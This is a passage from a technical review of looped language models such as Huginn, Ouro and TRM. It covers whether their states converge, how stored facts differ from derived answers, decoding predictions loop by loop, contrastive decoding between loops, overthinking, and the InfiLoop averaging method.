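Other studies of Huginn disagree about whether its states settle. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) tracked the keys, the vectors that attention uses to find relevant positions. Their relative change from one iteration to the next fell steadily from 54% to 1.4%. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) treats a token as converged once its hidden state changes by less than 2% per iteration. By this measure, tokens converge at different depths, and a later token may converge before an earlier one. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) examined 2,585 tokens from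 seven kinds of task and reports that none of them settled. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as settling, since a state that still changes by 1% at every iteration meets the 2% standard without having stopped moving.

Whether Huginn would reach a single answer if left to run depends on how its state behaves. If the state comes to rest at a fixed point s*, then s* = R(e, s*), and the coda gives the same probabilities at every later iteration. If the state enters an orbit and one token is far more probable than the others, that token stays ahead all the way round and the answer never changes. If two tokens are close, the answer could depend on where in the orbit the loop stops. Blayney and colleagues classified states, not answers, so their counts do not show how often an orbit changes the answer. If the state drifts, a stable answer over 128 iterations does not guarantee the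 same answer over the next 128.

Even a perfect fixed point determines only the probabilities for the next token. An answer of a hundred tokens involves a hundred such limits, each depending on the text the model has already written. Any definition of knowledge based on the limit has to account for this series of limits as well as for the orbits.

### Whether the iterations are reasoning steps

Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn as reasoning in its hidden states. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Huginn's iterations work like the steps of a written chain of thought. They used problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should become prominent in its hidden state some iterations before 7.

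Lu and colleagues told the model to answer immediately, ran it for 16 iterations and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked among all possible tokens. They analysed 67 problems that the model answered correctly and in which both results were single digits. Both rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result generally ranked higher, so the expected delay did not appear. In most of the examples, however, the two changed places at around the sixth iteration. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer then, but they leave the question open.

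Their results depended heavily on the readout. After the fourth layer of the core, the coda turned the state into digits, while the model's output step alone produced unrelated words such as "friendships". After the first layer, the output step often gave digits and the coda gave general words such as "answer". Blayney and colleagues offer a reason for such differences by proving that when the core as a whole reaches a fixed point, each of its layers reaches its own fixed point, and these can differ. Even a settled state can therefore pass through four different positions in every iteration, so a claim about what the state contains "at iteration 10" should also name the layer.

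Lu and colleagues also tested whether depth could replace written steps on GSM8K. When the model had to answer at once, its accuracy rose from 3.1% at 4 iterations to 4.9% at 32 and was no higher at 256. With written steps, it solved up to 38% of the problems.

This is good evidence that Huginn's loop does not substitute for a long chain of thought. The evidence against shorter sequences of hidden steps is weaker. Huginn got only 19% of the simple arithmetic problems right, so the 67 problems may include many that it had more or less memorized. Each iteration also contains four layers, which may be enough to do both steps of 2 × 3 + 1 before the first or second measurement. And the model could store an intermediate result in a form that doesn't resemble any token. Lu and colleagues say their results do not rule out hidden reasoning.

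Other results suggest gradual refinement. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on Huginn's hidden states to pick the right answers to ARC-Easy questions. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first ten iterations and then levelled off. In a much smaller looped model, Pappone and colleagues found that the state's movements within a loop shrank quickly over 5 to 10 iterations, which they also interpret as refinement. A core that mainly improves the state it receives would fit how Geiping and colleagues truncated the gradients.

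*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* goes further and concludes that the loop gains nothing from added depth. This is wrong for Huginn in general, because accuracy on ARC-Easy rises from 49% to 69% between 4 and 16 iterations. The conclusion is fair for GSM8K without written steps, and nearly so for most benchmarks beyond 16 iterations. Refinement can let the model answer questions it would otherwise guess at, even if its intermediate states never resemble written steps.

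### What "one pass" means for Huginn

Every row of the accuracy table describes a single forward pass. Huginn can get an MMLU question wrong at 8 iterations and right at 16, without writing any reasoning in either case. The claim "Huginn knows the answer in one pass" is therefore neither true nor false unless it specifies the number of iterations. The same claim about an ordinary transformer needs no such number, because its stack of layers is fixed.

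One could adopt 32 iterations as the standard, because training averaged about that many. This would make results comparable, but training also used other depths, and the model often needs far fewer iterations. With the stopping rule instead, the number of iterations would again depend on the question, and someone would still have to choose the threshold.

For Huginn, the budget b in the template must specify at least how many tokens the model may write and how many iterations it performs for each. Neither number can simply replace the other. On GSM8K, the model scored 0% with written steps and one iteration per token, about 5% with 32 iterations and no written steps, and 42% with both written steps and 32 iterations. The prompts differed somewhat between these tests, but those differences are unlikely to explain the gap. A budget stated only as "500 tokens" could therefore describe a model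 that solves none of these problems or one that solves 42% of them.

If tokens stop at different depths, a full account of the budget must also include the iterations spent on earlier tokens, since later ones draw on their states. At very small depths, the random starting state may also affect the answer, in which case it would be more accurate to report how often the model gives an answer than whether it does. Geiping and colleagues released Huginn's weights and code, so anyone can measure all of this, but outsiders can't do so for a model with an undisclosed budget, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

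## The Ouro models: what looping adds to stored facts

On OpenBookQA, adding a relevant fact to Huginn's prompt helped far more than doubling its iterations. Looping may therefore help a model use facts without helping it store more of them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on small models trained on artificial data. The paper also introduced Ouro, a family of full-size looped language models.

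### Looping the whole stack

Ouro comes in two sizes, one with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and one with 2.6 billion in 48. Unlike Huginn, which loops only its four middle layers, Ouro loops the entire stack, so four loops of the smaller model apply 96 layers in total. The text enters only at the first loop, and each later loop starts from the vectors the previous one produced.

Zhu and colleagues trained the models on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn was trained on. Most came from web pages, with more mathematics and code in the later stages. Training began with eight loops, but the loss kept jumping, so they cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens. With four loops, the 1.4-billion model solved 78.9% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3 4B, an ordinary transformer almost three times its size. On the MMLU exam questions, which depend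 more on stored knowledge, Qwen3 scored 73.2% and the Ouro model 67.4%. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned both Ouro models on worked solutions to produce "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning as well as looping.

### The exit gate

After every loop, Ouro's output layer can turn the current state into a prediction, and an exit gate gives a probability of stopping there. The gate works like PonderNet's halting unit, but it uses a threshold instead of a random draw to decide when to stop, and it assigns all the remaining probability to the last loop.

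If training only rewarded good predictions, the gate would soon choose the last loop every time. Later loops usually predict a little better, so the gate shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which attracts still more probability. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues subtract a bonus for spreading the probability out:

loss = sum over loops t of p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p)

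Here p(t) is the probability of exiting at loop t, ℓ(t) is the prediction loss at that loop, and H(p) is the entropy of the exit probabilities. Entropy is zero when one loop has all the probability and highest, at log 4 ≈ 1.39, when four loops share it equally. Suppose β is 0.05, its value for most of the training, and the four losses are 2.10, 2.05, 2.02 and 2.00. Always using the last loop gives a total of 2.00. An even spread gives an average loss of 2.04 minus a bonus of 0.07, or about 1.97, which is lower. If the first loss were 3.00, an even spread would give a total of about 2.20, and avoiding the first loop would give a lower one.

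The gate can also collapse in the other direction. When *Closing the Loop* (2026) retrained a model with a similar recipe, the gate sometimes learned to exit after the first loop. The later loops then received no training signal, and the model became in effect an ordinary transformer. The prediction loss did not reveal the collapse while it was happening. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start prevented the collapse, and a larger β let the model recover.

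In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. They based the gate's target probability of continuing on how much the next loop reduces the loss. With the paper's constants, this target is still 0.44 when another loop brings no improvement, so even then training pushes the gate only slightly toward stopping. The extra training nevertheless raised MMLU accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 loops.

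The released gate adapts less to individual tokens than this result might suggest. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all tokens exited at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and none at loop 1. Most tokens exited at the same loop as their neighbour. They attribute this to the entropy bonus, which applies to each token separately and so pushes easy and hard tokens towards a similar spread across loops. They propose applying it to the average over many tokens instead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the gate on 50 questions and found no robust advantage over randomly assigning the same mix of depths.

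The exit loop also does not measure how much computation Ouro performed. Wu and colleagues point out that the released code runs every loop for every token and selects the exit state afterwards.

### Counting stored facts in bits

The first controlled experiment, called Capo, measures how many facts a model can memorize. Its training texts are short biographies of invented people, each with a gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A program picks each attribute at random, independently of the name. A model can't work out by reasoning where Layla Jack Beasley was born, so if it gives the right city, it must have stored it.

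Random attributes also make the facts countable. Choosing one of K equally likely values takes log₂ K bits, so a city from a list of 200 takes 7.64 bits. The other attributes have 2 genders, 67,200 birth dates, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. Together they come to about 47.6 bits per person. Zhu and colleagues then subtract what the model still gets wrong:

bits learned about a person = 47.6 − remaining prediction loss in bits

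A model that gives the correct city a probability of ½ has a remaining loss of 1 bit, so it has learned 6.64 of the 7.64 bits. A model that gives it a probability of 1/200 has learned nothing. Counting in bits gives partial credit for remembering, for example, the year of a birth date but not the day. The count also includes the names, because a model that has memorized which 20,000 names occur out of 160 million possible ones has learned about 13 bits per name. In total, the facts about 20,000 people amount to roughly 1.2 million bits.

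Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on 20,000 to 500,000 biographies, showing each biography 1,000 times. They compared models that ran once with models of the same size that looped four times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, repeated the test with one, four and eight loops, and the amounts stored again matched at every model size.

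These comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed but let depth vary. A 24-layer stack that loops four times is as deep as an ordinary 96-layer model, but its layers can store only about a quarter as many facts. If the 2-bit figure carries over, looping is a poor substitute for extra layers for tasks that mainly require storing facts.

### Arithmetic without written steps

The second experiment, Mano, requires very little storage. The model reads an arithmetic expression and must give the answer as its next token. All calculations are modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each operator comes before the numbers it applies to, which means "+ × 7 5 9" is (7 × 5) + 9. The product 35 leaves a remainder of 12, and adding 9 gives 21.

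Complete tables for addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23 have 1,587 entries, or about 7,200 bits. Even the smallest models in the experiment have millions of parameters, so they have ample room to store this. The difficulty is applying the tables up to 24 times in the right order.

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers, where 3 ⊗ 4 means three layers looped four times. Guessing would score about 4%.

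| Layers ⊗ loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ⊗ 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 ⊗ 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 ⊗ 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 ⊗ 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 ⊗ 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 ⊗ 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 ⊗ 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Looping helped at every size and difficulty level. Two layers looped six times also did better than twelve separate layers, which have six times as many layer parameters and use the same number of layer applications.

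The result does not depend on the transformer design. In July 2026, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) repeated Mano in *CHASE* with Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running state of fixed size. They compared four models that all apply 24 layers:

| Layers ⊗ loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations | Same layers without looping, 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
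| 24 ⊗ 1 | 96.1 | 89.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 12 ⊗ 2 | 95.7 | 82.0 | 38.4 | 22.7 |
| 6 ⊗ 4 | 97.9 | 82.4 | 59.9 | 8.0 |
| 4 ⊗ 6 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 7.5 |

A model with four layers looped six times was almost always right on the hardest expressions, while one with 24 separate layers was right only slightly more than a third of the time. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere, and with 16 operations both 12 ⊗ 2 and 6 ⊗ 4 did worse than 24 ⊗ 1. Both studies report the best of three training runs, so the tables show what these designs can achieve rather than their typical results.

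The 24 ⊗ 1 and 4 ⊗ 6 models have the same depth, so depth cannot explain the gap between them. The model with 24 separate layers could do everything the looped one does if its layers were six copies of the same four, but training did not find that solution. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights leaves fewer possible solutions to search through. A failure on Mano, like the multiplication failures that Bai and colleagues studied, can therefore come from what the model learned, even when it has enough depth for the task.

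### Questions that combine several facts

Mano involves few facts and many steps. Zhu and colleagues also tested a task that needs both stored facts and several steps, using 500 invented people and 20 relations between them. Questions of this kind typically ask for something like the teacher of someone's instructor, and the ones in this test combined three such facts. A six-layer model needed fewer training questions to learn the task when it looped two or four times than when it ran once. The four-loop model also learned faster than an ordinary model with 24 layers.

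Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They trained models on 40,000 single facts but kept 5% of those facts out of all the combined training questions. They then asked two-step questions built only from that 5%. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers failed completely, while a four-layer model looped twice learned to answer them. The eight-layer model found the intermediate result but couldn't complete the second step, because it had not stored those facts in its later layers. A looped model runs the same layers again, so each fact is available at every loop. This removes the problem that Balesni and colleagues tried to fix by training facts into particular layers.

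Longer chains need more loops. Massoli and colleagues found that one of Kohli and colleagues' models reached 80% accuracy on six-step questions after four loops and on twelve-step questions after six. While the model worked on ten-step questions, they also replaced the part of its state that encoded the current intermediate result with the same part from another question. When they did this at loops 2 to 5, the model's final answer followed from the substituted result in 79–97% of cases, compared with 10–21% for random changes of the same size. The model was therefore using its intermediate results, which Lu and colleagues could not establish for Huginn. But these models were trained only on chains of this kind, so Ouro may not work the same way.

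### Stored and derived answers on ordinary benchmarks

Capo and Mano together suggest distinguishing stored answers, which a model retrieves from its weights, from derived answers, which it works out from stored facts or rules. Looping adds little to what a model stores, but it greatly expands what the model can learn to derive.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MMLU by comparing Ouro's accuracy after one loop and after four. Elementary mathematics rose from 31% to 79% and formal logic from 24% to 58%, while virology rose only from 44% to 50% and the global facts category from 36% to 39%. They regard this as strong support, but some subjects in their full list don't fit the pattern. Geography rose from 44% to 82% and world religions from 42% to 73%, although both seem to depend heavily on memory. Abstract algebra rose only from 27% to 36%. Ouro may also be bad at understanding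 questions and comparing options after one loop, which would lower its one-loop scores in every subject.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* gives clearer support. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) let each layer of a 12-layer model repeat up to three times. Its prediction loss on mathematics fell by 22%, to below that of an ordinary 36-layer model. Its accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 47.7% to 50.1%, but the 36-layer model reached 52.3%. Allowing five or seven repeats brought no clear further gain in commonsense accuracy. Adding trainable memory for extra storage did not reliably help, raising that accuracy to 51.1% with one starting setting but lowering it with two others.

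Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in text prediction. Among Mamba models that apply 24 layers in total, the one with 24 separate layers had a perplexity of 16.2, compared with 18.2 for 12 ⊗ 2 and 20.0 for 6 ⊗ 4. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one on the hardest Mano problems. Predicting ordinary text requires many stored facts and patterns, so models with more separate weights have an advantage.

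### More loops than in training

Both Ouro models finished training with four loops, but the same weights can run for more. The table gives the accuracy of the 2.6-billion-parameter models on MMLU and on two sets of competition problems, OlympiadBench and the 2024 AIME.

| Loops | MMLU (base model) | OlympiadBench (Thinking) | AIME 2024 (Thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
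| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

MMLU accuracy falls slowly after the fourth loop, but accuracy on the competition problems collapses. This is probably because a written solution takes thousands of predictions, rather than the single one needed for an MMLU answer, so a small loss of quality at each token can ruin the whole solution. Huginn held up better at large depths, perhaps because its training varied the number of iterations.

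Although some results get worse after four loops, Ouro's replies to a set of harmful requests continued to become safer up to eight. The best number of loops therefore depends on the test. A model can also know an answer after fewer than eight loops but no longer know it after eight.

### Whether the answer changes between loops

The later loops seem to do more than confirm an early answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, many of them ambiguous. The task was to decide whether both questions in a pair meant the same thing. The answers after loops 2 and 3 matched for 551 pairs, and those after loops 2 and 4 matched for only 361. From loop 4 onwards, neighbouring loops gave the same answer almost every time. Linear probes on the state at the end of one loop also failed to predict the next loop's answer reliably.

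Zhu and colleagues conclude that each loop contributes to the decision. The answers were clearly not fixed from the start, since only 36% of them agreed between loops 2 and 4. But agreement that low is odd for a yes-or-no question, because unrelated answers split evenly between "yes" and "no" would agree about half the time. The model reversed most of its answers, and a general shift from "yes" towards "no", or the reverse, could produce this without any closer consideration of the individual pairs.

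Olszowiec and colleagues found a different pattern in ordinary text. In most of the eight looped models they studied in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), the large majority of generated tokens reached their final top prediction at the first loop. Ouro's gate stopped several loops after the answer had settled. Later loops thus seem to matter for a minority of tokens, though these may include the ones that determine whether a solution is right. Researchers can also contrast an early loop's predictions with a later one's to improve the output.

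### Whether recall also takes several loops

If looping matters mainly for derived answers, a definition of knowledge needs a computation budget mainly for those answers. But recalling a stored fact can also take several steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for example, failed to recall a quarter or more of the facts they had encoded when they answered without thinking first.

Massoli and colleagues examined this in small looped models that had memorized biographies. They trained the models with a loss on the last loop only, then fitted a separate readout at each loop and measured how much each readout could recover. The table gives the average bits recovered per attribute, out of a possible 9.32. A negative number means the readout did worse than treating all values as equally likely.

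| People memorized | Bits after loop 1 of 8 | Bits after loop 8 | Loops to reach 95% of final bits, 8-loop model | The same, 4-loop model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.32 | 8.93 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 50,000 | −0.09 | 8.93 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | −0.56 | 8.93 | 6.7 | 3.8 |

Recall took several loops, and more when the model had memorized more. Someone who tested the last model after one loop would conclude that it had memorized nothing. The model's confidence was a poor guide to when to stop looping. A rule that stopped once its top prediction reached 50% used little more than one loop and was right only 1% of the time.

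But the delay depended on how the models were set up and trained. The eight-loop models needed almost twice as many loops as the four-loop models to recall the same facts with the same number of layers. When Massoli and colleagues trained matching models with a loss and a separate output adjustment at every loop, about 8.9 bits were available after the first loop in all eight configurations, and the final amount hardly changed. Because they changed the loss and the output together, the experiment does not show which mattered more. The weights held the facts in a form that a single pass through the layers could retrieve, provided training had rewarded early retrieval.

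The objection is therefore correct that a test of stored facts must state its budget. A failure at a small budget can reflect how the model was trained to schedule its recall, so it does not show that the fact is missing. But a larger budget can reveal only so many stored facts, because the weights hold a limited number of bits. Testing the model at the depth where recall is best gives an estimate of what it has stored. Derived answers have no comparable limit, since a longer chain of the same facts can always require more loops.

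One model can store an answer that another has to derive. The 500 people and 20 relations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment allow at most 10,000 single facts, which take about 66,000 bits, but 800,000 three-step questions. A large enough model that had seen the answers to all those questions could memorize them in about 5.3 million bits and answer at once. A model that had seen only the single facts would need enough depth to combine them. Whether an answer needs a large budget therefore depends on what the model saw in training as well as on the question.

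## Reading a looped model's answer at each iteration

A looped model normally uses only the prediction from its last loop, but researchers can also decode predictions from earlier loops to see how the answer forms within a single forward pass.

### Eight models, loop by loop

In the broadest study of this kind, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (October 2026), Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues recorded what eight models predicted after every loop. They used each model's own output layers and trained no probes. Their prompts included mathematics problems, simple arithmetic, harmful and harmless requests, and questions about short passages.

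The four Ouro models and LoopUS, a looped model built from the ordinary model Qwen3-1.7B, receive the prompt only once, at the start. Olszowiec and colleagues call these carry loops because the state has to carry the prompt from one loop to the next. The other three models, Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, are re-read loops, which receive the prompt again at every iteration. The Ouro models ran for six loops, two more than in training, and Huginn ran for 16, half its training average.

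Within the prompt, each loop's prediction can be checked against the actual next token. In the model's own reply, it can only be compared with the token the model went on to write, so a match from an early loop shows only that it agreed with the last loop, which may be wrong.

For each token of a reply, Olszowiec and colleagues found the decision iteration, the first loop after which the top prediction stays the same. If the top predictions over six loops are 5, 7, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the decision iteration is 3. In the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76–89% of tokens had their final prediction at the first loop. In LoopUS, 33% did, rising to 96% at the second. Huginn was the only model in which this share rose gradually, from 33% to 90% after 8 to 11 iterations. Because early predictions often match the final ones, developers can save time by drafting upcoming tokens from an early loop and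 then checking them at full depth, as in the system *LoopAhead* (2026) describes.

The larger Thinking model solved hardly any AIME 2024 problems with one loop, even though it had settled 90% of its tokens on mathematics problems by then. One reason is that the few undecided tokens can ruin a long solution. Another is that the first loop had an easier job in this study, because it was continuing a text that the full six loops had written. That text already contained the plan and the intermediate results, which a model running only one loop has to write itself. An early decision about a token is therefore much weaker evidence of what the model knows than an early answer to the problem.

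The looped models changed their predictions about as often on hard mathematics problems as on easy ones. Between the easiest and hardest of five levels, the number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model. But Huginn did change its predictions more often on arithmetic with longer numbers, 1.7 times per token with three-digit numbers and 1.3 with one-digit numbers. Perhaps these models mostly handle harder problems by writing more tokens.

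A model's state and its prediction also don't always stabilize together. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its last movements were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. Huginn's states settled at 98–99% of tokens, but its top prediction changed about one and a half times on the way. The smaller base Ouro model's states settled at only 10–19% of tokens, although most of its predictions were fixed from the first loop.

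### Whether the last loop predicts best

The table gives the percentage of prompt tokens that each model predicted correctly, averaged over five sets of prompts. The "best loop" is the most accurate single loop for each set. The last column counts a token as correct if at least one loop predicted it.

| Model | Loops run | First loop | Best loop | Last loop | Any loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.1 |
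| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 6 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 56.8 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 6 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 54.5 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| Parcae | 8 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 45.4 |
| Huginn | 16 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 43.7 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 49.3 |

The re-read loops improved and then levelled off. The base Ouro models were best at the third or fourth loop, which fits their having been trained with four. The Thinking models ended up worse than they started. In the smaller one, the later loops corrected 7.0% of all tokens but changed 9.1% from right to wrong. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy also grew.

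The Thinking models solve far more competition problems with three or four loops than with one, so it would be wrong to conclude that they should stop after one. The developers had tuned these models to write solutions, which is a different task from predicting the words of somebody else's question.

### Contrasting an early loop with the last one

Earlier predictions can also help to improve the final one. Contrastive decoding, a method from ordinary language models, compares a strong model's scores with a weak model's and favours the tokens that the strong model prefers by more. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, apply it within a single looped model. The last loop serves as the strong predictor and the first loop as the weak one:

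guided score = z_R + ω × (z_R − z₁)

Here z₁ and z_R are a token's scores after the first and last loops, before the model converts them to probabilities, and ω sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose token A's score rises from 1 to 4 and token B's rises from 3 to 4.1. Without the contrast, the model would choose B. With ω at 0.5, A scores 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and B scores 4.1 + 0.55 = 4.65, so the model chooses A.

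One real example is a science question about which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest. After its last loop, the smaller Ouro model scored "an earthquake" very slightly higher than "a tornado". But the score for "a tornado" had risen much more since the first loop, so contrasting the two loops put "a tornado" ahead.

The method, LoopCD, needs no training. One version applies the method less strongly when the model clearly prefers one token. It raised the larger Thinking model's score on AIME 2024 from 61.88% to 73.33%, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, a gain of between three and four of the 30 problems. Another version subtracts hidden states before they reach the output layers. It raised Huginn's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 22.56% to 31.71%, or from 37 to 52 of the 164 problems.

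LoopCD can also make up for some missing iterations. On a set of seven multiple-choice tests, Huginn scored about one point higher with LoopCD at 16 iterations than with normal decoding at 32. Changing the readout can therefore raise a score, just as adding iterations can.

A month earlier, Yu, So and Park (2026) had published *LoopCD*, which describes a separate method with the same name and a similar formula. The method raised Huginn's score on the GSM8K word problems from 33.2% to 36.6%. They also tried subtracting predictions made from a noisy copy of the final state. This barely improved Huginn's score and lowered Ouro's by 1.7 points, so the early loop's prediction contributes something that a randomly damaged one does not.

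### What the normal output leaves unused

These gains show that a model's states contain information about the right answer that its last prediction does not fully use, but not that the early loop already had the answer. Liu and colleagues tried different loops as the weak predictor on ARC-Challenge. Huginn's first iteration was the most useful, adding 3.1 points, although its own accuracy was only 22.8%, below chance. Parcae's sixth iteration was slightly more accurate than that model's final prediction but added only one point. The gain comes from the direction in which the scores moved between the two loops.

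The contrast mostly changes close decisions. In four models, it raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points on the 20% of ARC-Challenge questions where the model was least certain, and by at most 0.4 points on the 20% where it was most certain. This is quite different from a model firmly holding an answer that it does not report. Under Gekhman and colleagues' ranking definition, though, ranking close candidates better still counts as knowing more. In the template, LoopCD is a new readout R at the same budget b.

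Part of the gain also comes from tuning. Liu and colleagues chose the strength and the early loop after trial runs. When Yu and colleagues used one setting for every test instead of the best setting for each, the gain for Ouro on HumanEval fell from 4.9 to 1.8 points, though Huginn's gain stayed at 6.1.

Liu and colleagues also report that scores fell on some tests. They tried LoopCD with a fixed strength and with a strength that adapts to the model's certainty, and the table shows the lower of the two results. WinoGrande questions are about what an ambiguous word refers to, and PIQA questions are about everyday physical tasks. Looped-Qwen3 is an ordinary model that repeats four of its middle layers, though it wasn't trained to do so.

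| Model | Test | Normal decoding | With LoopCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | WinoGrande | 70.80 | 68.35 |
| Ouro 2.6B | WinoGrande | 77.66 | 75.93 |
| Parcae 1.3B | PIQA | 72.03 | 70.35 |
| Huginn, 32 iterations | GSM8K | 42.91 | 41.62 |
| Looped-Qwen3 | GSM8K | 85.29 | 84.15 |
| Looped-Qwen3 | AIME 2024 | 64.79 | 61.04 |

The last row shows Looped-Qwen3 solving fewer AIME problems per attempt, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts rose from 82.9% to 86.1%. Too strong a contrast lowers accuracy much more. With ω at 1, the smaller Ouro model lost 20 points on GSM8K.

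Yu and colleagues describe a case in which the contrast spoiled a correct answer. Huginn was working out 43 × 3 and had written "1". Both the early and the final iteration ranked "2" first as the next digit, which leads to 129. The early iteration gave it a slightly higher probability, so the formula penalized the 2 and chose a comma, and the model wrote 1,293. Someone who judged Huginn by this readout would conclude that it did not know the product, even though both iterations were getting it right. Across GSM8K, the contrast corrected about three answers for every two it spoiled.

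### Overthinking

Running more loops can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that recurrent networks trained on easy mazes and other puzzles could solve harder ones by running for more iterations. A year later, Bansal and colleagues found that such networks got worse if they ran for too long, and called this overthinking. They reduced it by giving the network the original problem again at every iteration and by changing how they trained it.

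Huginn and the other re-read loops use the first of these remedies. Olszowiec and colleagues showed how much this remedy can matter by adding random noise to the state at the start of the loop. Noise four times the size of the state ruined the replies of every carry loop. Some replies were fluent but unrelated to the prompt, because the noise had erased the prompt from the state, the only place the model kept it. The re-read loops replied about as well as usual even with noise 50 times the size of the state.

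*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) studied overthinking in TRM, a 7-million-parameter Sudoku solver that fills in the whole board again after each update. TRM's accuracy on very hard puzzles peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. During the second half of that run, it overwrote 20.9% of its correct cells with a wrong digit at least once.

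TRM also lost complete solutions. Its state almost stopped changing soon after it solved a puzzle, but then the changes grew again. Within 36 further updates, it had lost 19.7% of the solutions in the comparison. Stopping the network when the changes became small might have saved many of them, but small changes did not mean that it had reached a lasting answer.

Such a network does not always overthink. Li and colleagues also retrained TRM with its published recipe, and this version's score rose from 73.6% in the standard test to 83.65% after 24,960 layers. A network's behavior at great depth therefore depends on its training as well as its design.

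In language models, late changes seem to help more often than they hurt, at least up to the depth used in training. In 2–3% of the tokens in Huginn's GSM8K solutions, a rival had led the final choice at some point in the second half of the model's 32 iterations. Yu and colleagues replaced each of these final choices with the strongest rival from those later iterations and let the model continue. This corrected wrong solutions at a rate of 9.9% and made right ones wrong at a rate of 23.9%.

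### How InfiLoop preserves earlier states

TRM passes only its newest state to the next iteration, so anything that the newest state has lost is gone. Li and colleagues propose InfiLoop, which passes on a weighted average of all the states so far. Each new output z_t of the repeated layers is only a candidate, and the network moves part of the way towards it:

h_t = h_{t−1} + γ_t × (z_t − h_{t−1})

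If the step size γ_t is 0, the state h stays as it was. If it is 1, the candidate replaces it completely, as in TRM. InfiLoop computes the step size by comparing the candidate's weight with the combined weight of the earlier ones:

γ_t = e_t ÷ (β × D_{t−1} + e_t)

D_t = β × D_{t−1} + e_t

A small learned scorer computes the weight e_t from the candidate. D is the running total of the weights, and β, which is about 0.44 after training, makes older candidates count for less. If every earlier candidate had a weight of 1, the discounted total β × D settles at about 0.79. A new candidate with a weight of 1 then gets a step size of 1 ÷ 1.79 = 0.56. One with a weight of 8 gets 0.91 and almost replaces the state, while one with a weight of 0.5 gets 0.39. The network needs to store only two running totals, however long it runs.

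The trained network behaved much like this example. Its average step size was about 0.40 while it was searching for a solution, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle, and fell to 0.56 within six updates. By then the candidates were nearly identical to the state, which changed by only 0.3% per update. In the comparison where TRM lost 19.7% of its solutions, InfiLoop lost none. When Li and colleagues trained a version that gave all candidates equal weight, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 84.1%, so averaging the states explains only part of the improvement.

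InfiLoop solved 97.9% of the puzzles in the main Sudoku-Extreme test. It was trained with 504 layers applied one after another. In a separate study of depth, it solved 90.9% of a fixed sample after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.74% after 24,960. Accuracy was still rising beyond 20,000 layers, but the last sevenfold increase in computation added only about 0.3 percentage points.

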